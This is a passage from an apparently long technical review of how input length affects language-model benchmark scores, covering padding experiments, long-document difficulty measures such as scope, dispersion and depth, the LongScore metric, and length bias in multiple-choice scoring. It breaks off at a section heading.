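*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, November 2026) compares two ways for GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 to handle the same long input. In one, the model received all of the text at once. In the other, it searched the text with software tools, read short excerpts and never held more than a fixed amount in its context, usually 16,000 tokens.

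Of their tests, BABILong is the closest to padding. It hides the facts for simple reasoning questions in the text of books, and its inputs ranged from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol answered 70.7% correctly when it received the whole input and 94.0% when it read selectively. Opus 4.5 improved from 67.1% to 92.0%, but the longest inputs exceeded its limit of 200,000 tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol's limit is 1.05 million tokens, so its errors are less likely to be due to a lack of room.

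The padding effect therefore seems to persist in GPT 5.6 Sol, at least at very long lengths. This comparison can't measure the effect of length alone, because selective reading also lets the model use a search tool, take several steps and generate more text to work with. The experiment by Belcak and colleagues also doesn't show how much a few thousand added tokens would lower GPT 5.6 Sol's score, though that length is closer to that of most benchmark items.

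### A limit of the model or a product of the filler

Critics could object that nobody inserts 30,000 spaces between a problem and its question. Models have probably seen few such inputs in training, so they might fail only because the input is strange. Masking is stranger still, since it leaves an empty gap between positions. Du and colleagues themselves link the losses to an uneven distribution of positions in the training data.

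Strangeness does not seem to be the main cause, however, because ordinary text did more harm than whitespace or jumbled text. Essays hurt Llama and Mistral more than whitespace did. When Chroma hid single sentences in essays and research papers, all 18 models retrieved them better after it shuffled the surrounding sentences. In *Reasoning Shift*, replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs left the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 almost unchanged, at 63.5% and 68.0%.

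Filler made of natural text can still make the whole input unnatural. When an essay separates a sum from the request to solve it, a model may reasonably spend effort working out why the essay is there. People who paste a long document into a chat usually do so because it is relevant to their question. On LongBench v2, which consists mostly of natural documents, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 1.8 points from selective reading, far less than on BABILong.

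The two explanations are compatible. A weakness that comes from gaps in training is still a weakness of the model, although further training might remove it. It also matters in practice for software agents, which accumulate old tool outputs and failed attempts that are irrelevant to their current step. A padding test is fairly realistic for such uses, but a large padding effect would matter little in practice for a benchmark of self-contained exam questions.

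Added text can also raise accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and found that many frontier models became better at arithmetic. GPT-5.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 98.5% to 100%.

### Why padding doesn't explain correlations among natural items

The padding effect is small, which is one reason to doubt that it explains the correlations in ordinary benchmarks. In Cabrera and colleagues' study of five models on mathematics problems, the failure rate was about 8 percentage points higher for each doubling in statement length. When *Reasoning Shift* added 64,000 tokens to olympiad problems, one of those five models, gpt-oss-120b, lost only 9.8 points.

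Adding 64,000 tokens to a problem of about 100 tokens doubles its length roughly nine times. The first doubling, which adds about 100 tokens, accounts for about 1 point of the loss if the loss is spread evenly over the doublings, but less than 0.02 points if it is spread evenly over the tokens.

The first few hundred tokens may do more harm than later ones, since they caused over a third of the shortening in Qwen3.5's reasoning. If accuracy fell in the same pattern, gpt-oss-120b would lose three or four points to them, which is less than half of the 8. In the formula *b* = β + γδ, most of *b* would then come from γδ, the tendency of longer problems to be harder. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different problems and the 8-point figure is imprecise.

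Padding also differs from the extra words in a natural item, many of which are relevant to the answer. In the earlier expression for the net effect of an added word, *eg* − *c*, padding has a useful share *e* of zero, so experiments that add it measure only the loss *c*.

Even *c* may differ between the two cases. Filler usually comes in one block that a model can recognise and skip, whereas the needless words in a wordy problem statement are mixed in with the conditions. Xu and colleagues instead rewrote GSM8K problems in a wordier form, which is closer to how natural items vary, although a rewrite can accidentally change the problem.

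## Long-document benchmarks: length, evidence and base ability

Adding filler to a short problem changes its length but not the work it requires. In a benchmark made from real documents, longer inputs often differ from shorter ones in other ways too. The question may need more facts, the facts may lie further apart, or the answer may take more steps. In *CL-bench* (2026), where models have to learn new material from the supplied text, every model scored lower as the text got longer. The paper suggests that extensive material is harder to learn from and that models may reason poorly over long inputs, but the scores alone can't show how much each contributes.

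A model that can't answer a question from one page will probably also fail when that page is part of a 300-page file, so its low score on long documents may have little to do with their length. This complicates comparisons between models. Some researchers now measure how much evidence and reasoning each question needs. Others compare a model's score on long text with its score on short text.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

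Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, proposed describing a long-document question by its scope, the minimum amount of information needed to answer it, and its dispersion, how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document has a large scope, because it requires the whole text, but low dispersion, because there is nothing to search for. They placed existing benchmarks on these two axes by their own judgement.

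Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned both ideas into formulas. Let *L* be the length of the document in tokens, *S* the number of tokens of evidence, and *H* the number of tokens from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Then

scope = *S*/*L*,

dispersion = (*H* − *S*)/(*L* − *S*).

Dispersion is the share of non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Reasoning depth, another added measure, is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. Any number of independent lookups counts as one step.

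Suppose a company report has 100,000 tokens, and its revenue for three successive years appears in tokens 10,001 to 10,200, 40,001 to 40,300 and 70,001 to 70,500. The evidence totals 1,000 tokens, so scope is 1%. *H* is 60,500, and dispersion is 59,500/99,000 = 0.60. To answer which of the two yearly increases was larger, the model has to look up three figures, calculate two increases and compare them, which makes six operations with a depth of three.

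Adding 100,000 irrelevant tokens to the end of the report lowers scope to 0.5% and dispersion to 0.30, although the question becomes no easier. Because both measures are relative, they need to be read together with length. Dispersion also depends almost entirely on the first and last passages. In the original report, it would still be 0.60 without the middle passage. Neither formula captures how obscurely the information is worded or how often it is repeated, both of which Goldman and colleagues included in dispersion.

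### The LURCH questions

Qin and colleagues used these measures to build LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept questions from 17 of those sources. Three sources, which cover financial reports, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, supply 71% of the final set.

The team dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the document. If a source didn't mark the evidence for a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted candidate passages, and the team expanded these to whole paragraphs or tables. They then kept the question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from those passages alone in all three attempts. Because at least one model could answer these questions from the passages, a failure on the full document is less likely to come from a faulty or impossible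 question. This check probably also removed some of the hardest long-document questions, those whose evidence Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find.

The median document has 103,000 tokens, and the median scope is 0.66%. All the evidence forms a single block in 11% of questions, and the median dispersion among the rest is 0.39. About 65% of questions need two or more dependent steps.

In LURCH, demands don't increase with document length. On a logarithmic scale, length correlates at −0.24 with scope, −0.18 with dispersion and −0.01 with depth. The correlation with scope is negative partly because length is the denominator of scope, and partly because of how people lengthened the documents. For the Wikipedia questions, earlier researchers had appended the full articles that the original passages cited, which added text without adding evidence. Whether a long-document benchmark confounds length with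 evidence therefore depends on where the extra text comes from.

### Estimating the effects

Four models answered each question three times: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. The outcome *y* is a model's mean score on a question, which can take values between 0 and 1 because some sources give partial credit. Qin and colleagues fitted a fractional logistic regression, which applies the usual logistic curve to such scores:

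E[*y*] = σ(α_task + α_model + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + β₄*x*₄), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The four *x* variables are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, each in units of its standard deviation. The term α_task gives each source its own baseline, so a source with long documents and hard questions can't create a length effect by itself. The term α_model likewise gives each model its own baseline, to account for differences in ability. The standard errors allow for correlation among the four models' scores on the same question, but not for correlation among questions that share a document.

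The team expressed the results in percentage points by calculating the expected score with a property at its 25th and 75th percentiles within each source, then averaging the differences. They also estimated how much a similar increase in length lowers the score when each of the other properties is low or high.

| Property | Change in score from 25th to 75th percentile (95% interval) | Cost of length when property is low | Cost of length when property is high |
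|---|---|---|---|
| Input length | −1.66 (−2.49 to −0.83) | | |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 (−3.07 to −1.20) | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 (−1.84 to −0.36) | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 (−2.35 to −0.85) | −1.16 | −1.82 |

At a given length, scores were lower when the evidence was broader or more dispersed, or when the reasoning was deeper. Scores also fell more with extra length when the evidence was dispersed (2.01 points, compared with 1.13). The shape of the logistic curve alone would produce about 0.10 of that 0.88-point difference, and the rest is statistically significant. The corresponding difference is also significant for the scope of the evidence, but not for the depth of reasoning (p = 0.18).

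The depth figure in the table is probably too small. In eight of the 17 sources, the questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles have the same depth, so the average counts these sources as zero. In the other nine, the change for depth is −3.02 points, larger than for length (−2.12) or scope (−2.72).

The length coefficient also overstates the estimated drop in scores from adding irrelevant text at a given level of dispersion. The regression holds scope constant, and scope is a proportion, so a document that doubles in length at constant scope also contains twice as much evidence. Adding only irrelevant text would lower scope, and lower scope is associated with higher scores.

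### How much the properties explain

These effects are small. Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed, but the loss is only 2 points on scores that average about 85%. The effects may be small partly because documents from the same source are often similar in length, so the 25th and 75th percentiles of length are close together.

The properties also add little to predictions of individual scores. Knowing only a question's source reduced prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, by 4.51%, while knowing only its length reduced it by 0.60%. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already included source, model and length reduced the error by a further 0.58%. In MMLU, too, a question's subject was much more informative than its word count.

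The averages also hide a difference between models in the association between scope and scores. Greater scope was associated with scores 1.55 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash (95% interval 0.42 to 2.68), but with lower scores for the other three models. The marked passages aren't necessarily the minimum needed, so a larger scope sometimes means that the answer appears in several places, and a good reader could benefit from the repetition. The selection may also have favoured Gemini 3.8 Flash, because models from the same family had found and checked much of the evidence. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

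Depth is the least certain of the three measurements. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each drew a graph of the reasoning for every question after seeing the correct answer. The depths from their graphs matched for 65.6% of questions and had a Spearman correlation of only 0.48. Two people compared the graphs for 40 questions, half of them chosen because the depths differed. One person accepted both graphs in 38 cases, and the other preferred Gemini's in 14 and GPT's in 3. The analysis uses only Gemini's graphs, and random errors in them would tend to make depth look less important than it is.

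A single source can also account for much of a result. Questions with both highly dispersed evidence and deep reasoning scored 8.0 points below the average for their source and model, the worst of any combination of two properties. But 62% of these questions came from SciTrek, the source with scientific papers. Among questions with highly dispersed evidence, those that needed deep reasoning scored 6.7 points below those that needed shallow reasoning, and this gap shrinks to 0.8 points when SciTrek is excluded.

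The team also reports that a question with several moderate demands tends to be harder than one with a single extreme demand. Scores were 5.4 points below average on the 164 questions that were above their source's median on all three properties but extreme on none. They were 2.8 points below average on the 345 questions that were extreme on one property and not above the median on the others. The difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

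All these results are associations. Questions with scattered evidence may differ from other questions in ways that the variables don't measure, such as ambiguous wording. Qin and colleagues suggest testing for causal effects by changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. This would apply the method of padding experiments to natural documents.

### Work that grows with the input

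Some tasks are designed to require more work as the input gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares three tasks that differ in this respect. Finding one phrase in unrelated text requires the same small piece of evidence at any length. OOLONG questions, such as which category is most common, cover a whole collection of short texts, so doubling the number of texts doubles the work. OOLONG-Pairs, the paper's own variant, requires finding all the pairs of entries that meet a condition. With *n* entries there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work.

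A score can then fall steeply with length even if the model handles long text as well as short text. Suppose a model performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of input length, and a single error makes the answer wrong. Its expected score would be as follows.

| Entries in the input | Task needs two entries | Task needs every entry | Task needs every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 95.6% |
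| 100 | 99.8% | 90.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 36.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's scores followed the same general pattern, declining faster, and from shorter lengths, on the tasks whose work grows faster with input length. It scored 44.0 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens of input, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000. The comparison isn't exact, because OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and requires a long list as the answer. But the questions aren't impossible for the model. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5 write programs that split the input and passed the pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs and 56.0 on OOLONG.

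Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the original benchmark in *Oolong*, tested whether accumulated errors on individual texts explain the decline. They chose texts that are easy to classify, such as clearly positive or negative reviews, and removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong. Then they gave four models the correct category of every text, so the models only had to select and count. Scores rose by 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs. Classification errors therefore explain little of the decline. The models mainly had trouble combining many small results, though errors could still accumulate in the counting.

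The scoring rule also makes long inputs harder. If the correct answer is a number *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, it scores 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|. A model that is 10% off scores 0.56 when the correct count is 20, but only 0.003 when it is 200. Larger collections have larger counts, so the same percentage error scores lower as the input grows.

Some of the lost points come from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 64% of the OOLONG questions built from classification data, although the input filled only a quarter of its context window. GPT-5 attempted 83% of these questions and got 44.5% of its attempts right. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% right. Multiplying these rates gives overall accuracies of about 37% for GPT-5 and 17% for GPT-5.2, which scored lower because it refused so often.

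Length may still affect scores apart from the work a question requires. The second part of OOLONG has questions about transcripts of role-playing games, such as how many spells the players cast. Much less of this text is relevant to each question, yet many models scored about the same on both parts at equal lengths. Bertsch and colleagues infer that handling long inputs better might improve results, whatever a model's reasoning ability. But the two parts differ in many ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

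### Different work at the same length

A cleaner way to separate work from length is to fix the length and vary the work. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests models on lists of random letter strings totalling about 128,000 tokens. The basic task is to find the one place where five consecutive strings are in alphabetical order. The harder version is to find the longest alphabetical run. The lists and the correct answers come from the same procedure in both versions, but in the harder one the model can't stop at the first run of five.

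Other versions add eight near misses, which are runs of five strings with two swapped. The near misses are either scattered through the list or clustered around the correct run. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort and a limit of about 16,000 output tokens.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
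| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Run of five, near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Run of five, near misses clustered | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Input length is nearly constant here, yet Opus 4.6's scores range from 1% to 98%. Clustering the near misses even helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Jain and Velingker suggest that the clustered near misses form a distinctive region, which draws the model to the right part of the list.

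Shortening the strings while keeping the number of tokens constant raised the number of strings from 26,000 to 60,000, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. A benchmark that records length only in tokens would give both lists the same length, although the second has 2.3 times as many strings to check.

Running out of output tokens was the main cause of failure. GPT-5.4 solved the basic task 62% of the time with an output limit of 16,000 tokens and 92% of the time with a limit of 128,000. A low score on a long input may therefore reflect the output limit. But raising the limit helped GPT-5.4 very little on the version with scattered near misses, and the model scored 10% on the list of 60,000 strings even with the higher limit.

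A short program can find alphabetical runs instantly, without a language model, and the sizes of these effects don't carry over to ordinary reading. When Jain and Velingker used the words of real documents instead of random strings, scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. Still, the experiment shows that inputs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

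### LongScore

A ranking on long documents may mostly reflect how good the models are at short ones, even if every model faces identical questions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence in *100-LongBench*, a benchmark of eight tasks, including retrieval, question answering and summarisation. For most of them, they took a document that contained what the model needed and added other documents of a similar kind until the input reached the chosen length.

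They define base ability as a model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. LongScore is the relative change from that base:

LongScore at length *l* = (score at length *l* − base ability)/base ability.

If model A scores 80 on short inputs and 60 on long ones, its LongScore is (60 − 80)/80 = −0.25. If model B scores 50 on short inputs and 45 on long ones, its LongScore is (45 − 50)/50 = −0.10. Model B ranks higher on LongScore because it loses a smaller share of its short-input score, even though model A gives more correct answers at both lengths.

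Yang and colleagues tested eight open models from 2024. The table shows their base ability, their average score on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and their average LongScore as a percentage, with ranks in brackets. The last column shows LongScore recalculated on the assumption that guessing earns 10 points.

| Model | Base ability | Average long score | LongScore | LongScore with 10-point floor |
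|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5 | 52.6 (1) | −22.2 (2) | −26.0 (2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.8 (3) | −31.1 (7) | −37.3 (6) |
| Phi-3 medium | 57.4 | 43.3 (2) | −24.7 (4) | −29.8 (3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 (4) | −30.7 (6) | −37.1 (5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.8 (7) | −32.1 (8) | −39.8 (7) |
| Phi-3 mini | 48.2 | 36.8 (5) | −23.9 (3) | −29.9 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.4 (6) | −17.5 (1) | −22.4 (1) |
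| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.5 (8) | −28.9 (5) | −44.1 (8) |

Llama 3.1 8B rises from sixth on the average score to first on LongScore, while Qwen2.5 14B falls from third to seventh. In a comparison of four of these models, Llama 3.1 8B moves from third to first, Qwen2.5 14B from first to last, and Llama 3.2 1B from last to second.

LongScore largely removes the influence of base ability. Across the eight models, Spearman's correlation with base ability is 0.89 for the average long score and −0.14 for LongScore. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but the difference is large. The low ranks of the two Qwen models also make sense, because their original limit was 32,000 tokens and Yang and colleagues extended it with an additional technique.

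Ordinary scores sometimes show the same thing when reported separately for each length. Yang and colleagues also applied LongScore to RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks. LWM, with a base score of 82.3, overtook Phi-3 medium, with a base score of 93.3. But LWM already had the higher ordinary score at 128,000 tokens, 65.0 against 46.1, which was not visible in the average over all lengths.

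### Guessing floors and weak models

LongScore counts every point of the base score as ability that a model could lose, which is wrong if some points come from guessing. If guessing alone gives a score of 25%, and two models with base scores of 80 and 40 both fall to 25 on long inputs, both have lost everything beyond guessing. But their LongScores are −0.69 and −0.38, so the weaker model looks more robust.

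If *B* is base ability, *S* the score on long inputs and *g* the score from guessing, a corrected measure is

(*S* − *B*)/(*B* − *g*).

This gives −1 for both models. For models A and B from the earlier example, B stays ahead after the correction if guessing scores below 40%. Above 40%, A is ahead. At 50%, the guessing rate for a yes-or-no question, B had no measurable base ability to lose.

Of the eight models in the table, Llama 3.2 1B is the most sensitive to this correction. It drops from fifth place to last if guessing earns as little as 6 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B stays first unless guessing earns about 20, so its good result is much less likely to come from guessing.

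The right floor for this benchmark, meaning the score expected from guessing, is hard to determine. In one task, the model reads a summary and must identify the passage it describes. Longer inputs contain more passages, so the chance of guessing correctly falls from 25% with four passages to under 2% with 64. A single floor for all lengths would be wrong, since a model's score could fall just because guesses were less likely to be correct.

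A model that breaks down may fail to produce even a guess. Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B beyond its 8,000-token limit, and its average score fell from 37.1 at 8,000 tokens to between 0.5 and 1.9 at longer lengths. LongScore has little left to measure when scores are this low. At the greatest length, the original model scored 0.99 against a base of 35.4, and a version adjusted for longer inputs scored 1.63 against a base of 32.5. Their LongScores are −97% and −95%, and neither model is of any use at that length.

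Even without guessing, LongScore can fall when a model improves. If developers raise model B's short-text score from 50 to 60 and its long-text score stays at 45, its LongScore drops from −0.10 to −0.25. A model that scores 5 on everything would have a perfect LongScore of zero. But the measure doesn't always favour weak models. A 10-point drop from a base of 50 gives −0.20, while the same drop from a base of 80 gives only −0.125.

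Low base scores also make LongScore noisy, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models each truly keep 80% of their base ability, one falling from 80 to 64 and the other from 10 to 8. With 100 right-or-wrong questions for the base and 100 at the longer length, the standard error of LongScore is about 0.07 for the strong model and 0.36 for the weak one. A model that does badly on the base questions by chance will also seem to cope better with length. If its true score is 50 at every length but its measured base score is 45, its expected LongScore is +0.11.

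### Averaging over the whole range of lengths

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, keep the level of the scores instead of dividing it out. They test models at lengths that double from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, draw a curve through the scores and take the area under it:

area = Σ (*l*ᵢ₊₁ − *l*ᵢ)(*s*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (*l*ₙ − *l*₀),

where *s*ᵢ is the score at length *l*ᵢ. A model that is better at every length always gets a larger area, so improving on short text can't lower the result. But the area doesn't separate base ability from robustness. With only two lengths, model A would get 70 and model B 47.5.

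The choice of length range strongly affects scores because the interval from 512,000 to 1 million tokens makes up half of the full range. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, seven of 26 models moved by at least two ranks. The overall score, which combines the areas with results on tasks of fixed length, fell by an average of 24.3%, with declines ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of this decline may be due to missing text, because the team cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit.

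The loss also varied by task within a single model. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth at the longer range of input lengths. Its retrieval score dropped from 88.2 to 47.3, but it still scored 98.0 on learning a task from examples in the input.

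## Multiple-choice options of different lengths

The answer options in a multiple-choice question often differ in length. A long option can be less likely to be chosen because of the arithmetic used in scoring, or more likely because the model tends to pick long options. The effect depends largely on how the evaluator determines the model's choice.

### Naming a letter or scoring the text

In the letter format, the prompt lists the options under the labels A to D, and the model answers with a label. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator calculates the probability of each option's full text as a continuation and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A hybrid format lists the options in the prompt but still compares the probabilities of their full texts.

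*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested both main formats on 15 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% in the cloze format. OLMo 7B became able to use the letter format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. The cloze format is therefore still useful for small or partly trained models.

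### Why summed log-probabilities favour short options

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option, and evaluators usually add the logarithms instead:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(tokenⱼ | question, earlier tokens).

A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero. Each extra token therefore lowers the sum, or at best leaves it unchanged.

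Suppose the correct option has eight tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and a wrong option has three tokens at −1.5 each. The sums are −8.0 and −4.5, so the wrong option scores higher. With natural logarithms, the model is about 33 times as likely to write the wrong option, although it gives each token of the correct one a higher probability. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.0 and −1.5, so the correct option scores higher.

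The summed log-probability of an option measures how likely the model is to write exactly those words. A long answer usually has many equivalent wordings that share the probability between them, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean that the model rates the answer as false. But on a benchmark scored by sums, the model will tend to get more items wrong when the correct option is long. The length of the correct option can then correlate negatively with correctness even if the model's knowledge of all the answers is equally good.

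### When dividing by length overcorrects

Oostermeijer (2026) shows in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing an option's log-probability by its length often overcorrects and creates a bias towards longer answers. The size of the length bias depends on how the lengths of the options are distributed, for both summed and averaged log-probabilities.

A simple model shows how this can happen. The first token of an answer is often hard to predict and the later ones easier, as with the end of a well-known name. Let the first token have a log-probability of −*f* and each later one −*d*. An option with *n* tokens then has

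sum = −*f* − *d*(*n* − 1),

average = −*d* − (*f* − *d*)/*n*.

If *f* is 3.0 and *d* is 0.5, a three-token option has a sum of −4.0 and an eight-token option has −6.5, so the sum favours the short one. The averages are −1.33 and −0.81, which favour the long one. In this model, the sum is neutral only if the later tokens are practically certain (*d* = 0), and the average only if all tokens are equally surprising (*f* = *d*).

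Two extra tokens lower the sum by 1.0 whether the option grows from one token to three or from 20 to 22, but they raise the average by 1.67 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second. Averages are therefore most distorted when some options are only a word or two long. If all the options for a question have the same number of tokens, the option with the highest sum also has the highest average.

Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, calculates the posterior probability of each option under an explicit prior, which is an assumption made before looking at the scores about how probable each answer length is. In general, such a prior adds a term to each option's log-probability that depends only on the option's length. In the example, a term that rose by 0.5 per token would bring both options to −2.5 and remove the preference. Bayesian accuracy removes linear effects of length, which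 change the score by the same amount for every added token. It needs no extra runs of the model. Oostermeijer found that it consistently had less length bias than sums or averages across benchmarks and different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

### Other corrections

Evaluators can also divide by characters or bytes. The widely used evaluation software from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports the plain sum as "acc" and the sum divided by the number of bytes as "acc_norm". EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that an average per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two models could give every text the same probability and still get different scores.

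Another approach subtracts the option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the option's probability. It corrects for unusual wording as well as length, but needs an additional run of the model. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) divides this difference by the absolute value of the log-probability without the question and calls the result NPSQ.

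The rules can give different answers for the earlier pair of options. In the table, the correct option is assumed to have 32 characters and the wrong one 20, with log-probabilities of −12.0 and −5.0 without the question.

| Rule | Correct option, 8 tokens | Wrong option, 3 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −8.0 | −4.5 | Wrong |
| Average per token | −1.0 | −1.5 | Correct |
| Average per character | −0.250 | −0.225 | Wrong |
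| PMI | 4.0 | 0.5 | Correct |
| NPSQ | 0.33 | 0.10 | Correct |

To see how easily the usual rules fail, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with an irrelevant greeting. With the sum, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Hello, everyone." in 93.19% of HellaSwag questions. The average per token selected a greeting of about 30 words in 41.30% of ARC-Challenge questions. NPSQ selected either greeting less than 0.17% of the time. The greetings were designed to defeat the rules and contain stock phrases that are probable in almost any context, so the percentages overstate the effect of length in ordinary questions. They still show that a model can be marked wrong for an answer it would probably never give if asked.

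*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models treat labels of different lengths inconsistently, even after standard length normalisation. To correct this, it calibrates the probability of the whole label.

### Choosing a rule for a benchmark

Gu and colleagues recommend different rules for different benchmarks. They use the plain sum for BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", because dividing by characters would give "yes" a small advantage for having one more letter. They divide by characters for HellaSwag and MMLU, and use PMI for ARC-Challenge, where the options often contain unexpected phrases.

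They based these choices largely on which rule gave the highest accuracy. For example, dividing by characters was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag. But high accuracy is weak evidence that a rule is neutral, because a rule that favours long options will also do well on a benchmark where the correct options tend to be long.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, instead looked for rules that give a steady signal during training. They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Dividing by the number of characters won only 55% of its comparisons with the alternatives. The cloze format won 76% of its comparisons for these models and 61% for three larger ones.

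The format can affect scores much more than the rule. In published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected, Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 13B by 0.8 points in the cloze format (60.2% to 59.4%) and by 11 points in the letter format (78.6% to 67.6%). Length bias probably explains only a small part of this change, since the letter format also lets a model compare the options before choosing.

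### Lengthening the options on MMLU

When the model answers with a letter, the evaluator doesn't add up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, so the scoring can't favour short options. If changing an option's length still changes the answer, the cause is how the model responds to the text.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, tested this by having GPT-4o write longer versions of the options without adding hints. "Paris", for instance, became "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then replaced either the correct option or one wrong option with its longer version and left the question unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU.

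| Model | One wrong option longer | Original options | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3 | 60.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 73.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6 | 85.4 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 65.5 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 | 78.8 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest model, scored 60.3 on the original questions, 89.0 with the correct options lengthened and 36.3 in the other altered version. These are a gain of 28.7 points and a loss of 24.0 from the original score, though the paper's abstract describes the loss as a drop from 89 to 36. The model must have answered at least 52.7% of the questions correctly in the first altered version and wrongly in the second. Its score with the correct options lengthened was also higher than GPT-4o's score on the original questions.

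Larger models lost far fewer of their correct answers when one wrong option was lengthened. The net loss was about 40% of originally correct answers for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11% for Qwen2.5 72B and 2% for GPT-4o. Gains from lengthening the correct option were also smaller for stronger models, but partly because these models had fewer errors to fix. As a share of the original errors, the net gain was 72% for the smallest Qwen model, 60% for the largest and 30% for GPT-4o. Perhaps length affects a model's choice mainly when the model is unsure.

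The effects were smaller on ARC-Challenge, where the models already made fewer mistakes. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 77.3% originally, 88.9% when the correct option was longer and 68.1% when a wrong one was longer. GPT-4o stayed between 95.5% and 97.1%.

### Length, hints and standing out

Some of the gain could come from hints in the new wording, since GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rewrote the options. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 rewritten MMLU questions by hand and found a problem in only one. The check could have missed subtle hints, but these can't easily explain why lengthening a wrong option lowered the scores.

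A more serious complication is that a single long option also stands out. When the team lengthened all three wrong options, a simple preference for length should have lowered scores sharply. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8%, almost the same as with the original options, GPT-4o scored 85.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. The correct option was now the only short one, which may have offset any preference for long text. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to relative length, but a preference for long options may explain only part of that sensitivity.

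Scores also depend on exactly how the options are rewritten. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% when the correct options had under 10 words, 75.3% when they had 10 to 20, and 84.0% when they had over 20. The pattern was less steady for wrong options of the same lengths, where it scored 64.5%, 60.7% and 61.6%. These three scores are all well above the 53.6% in the main experiment, where the instructions set no word limit.

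### Newer models

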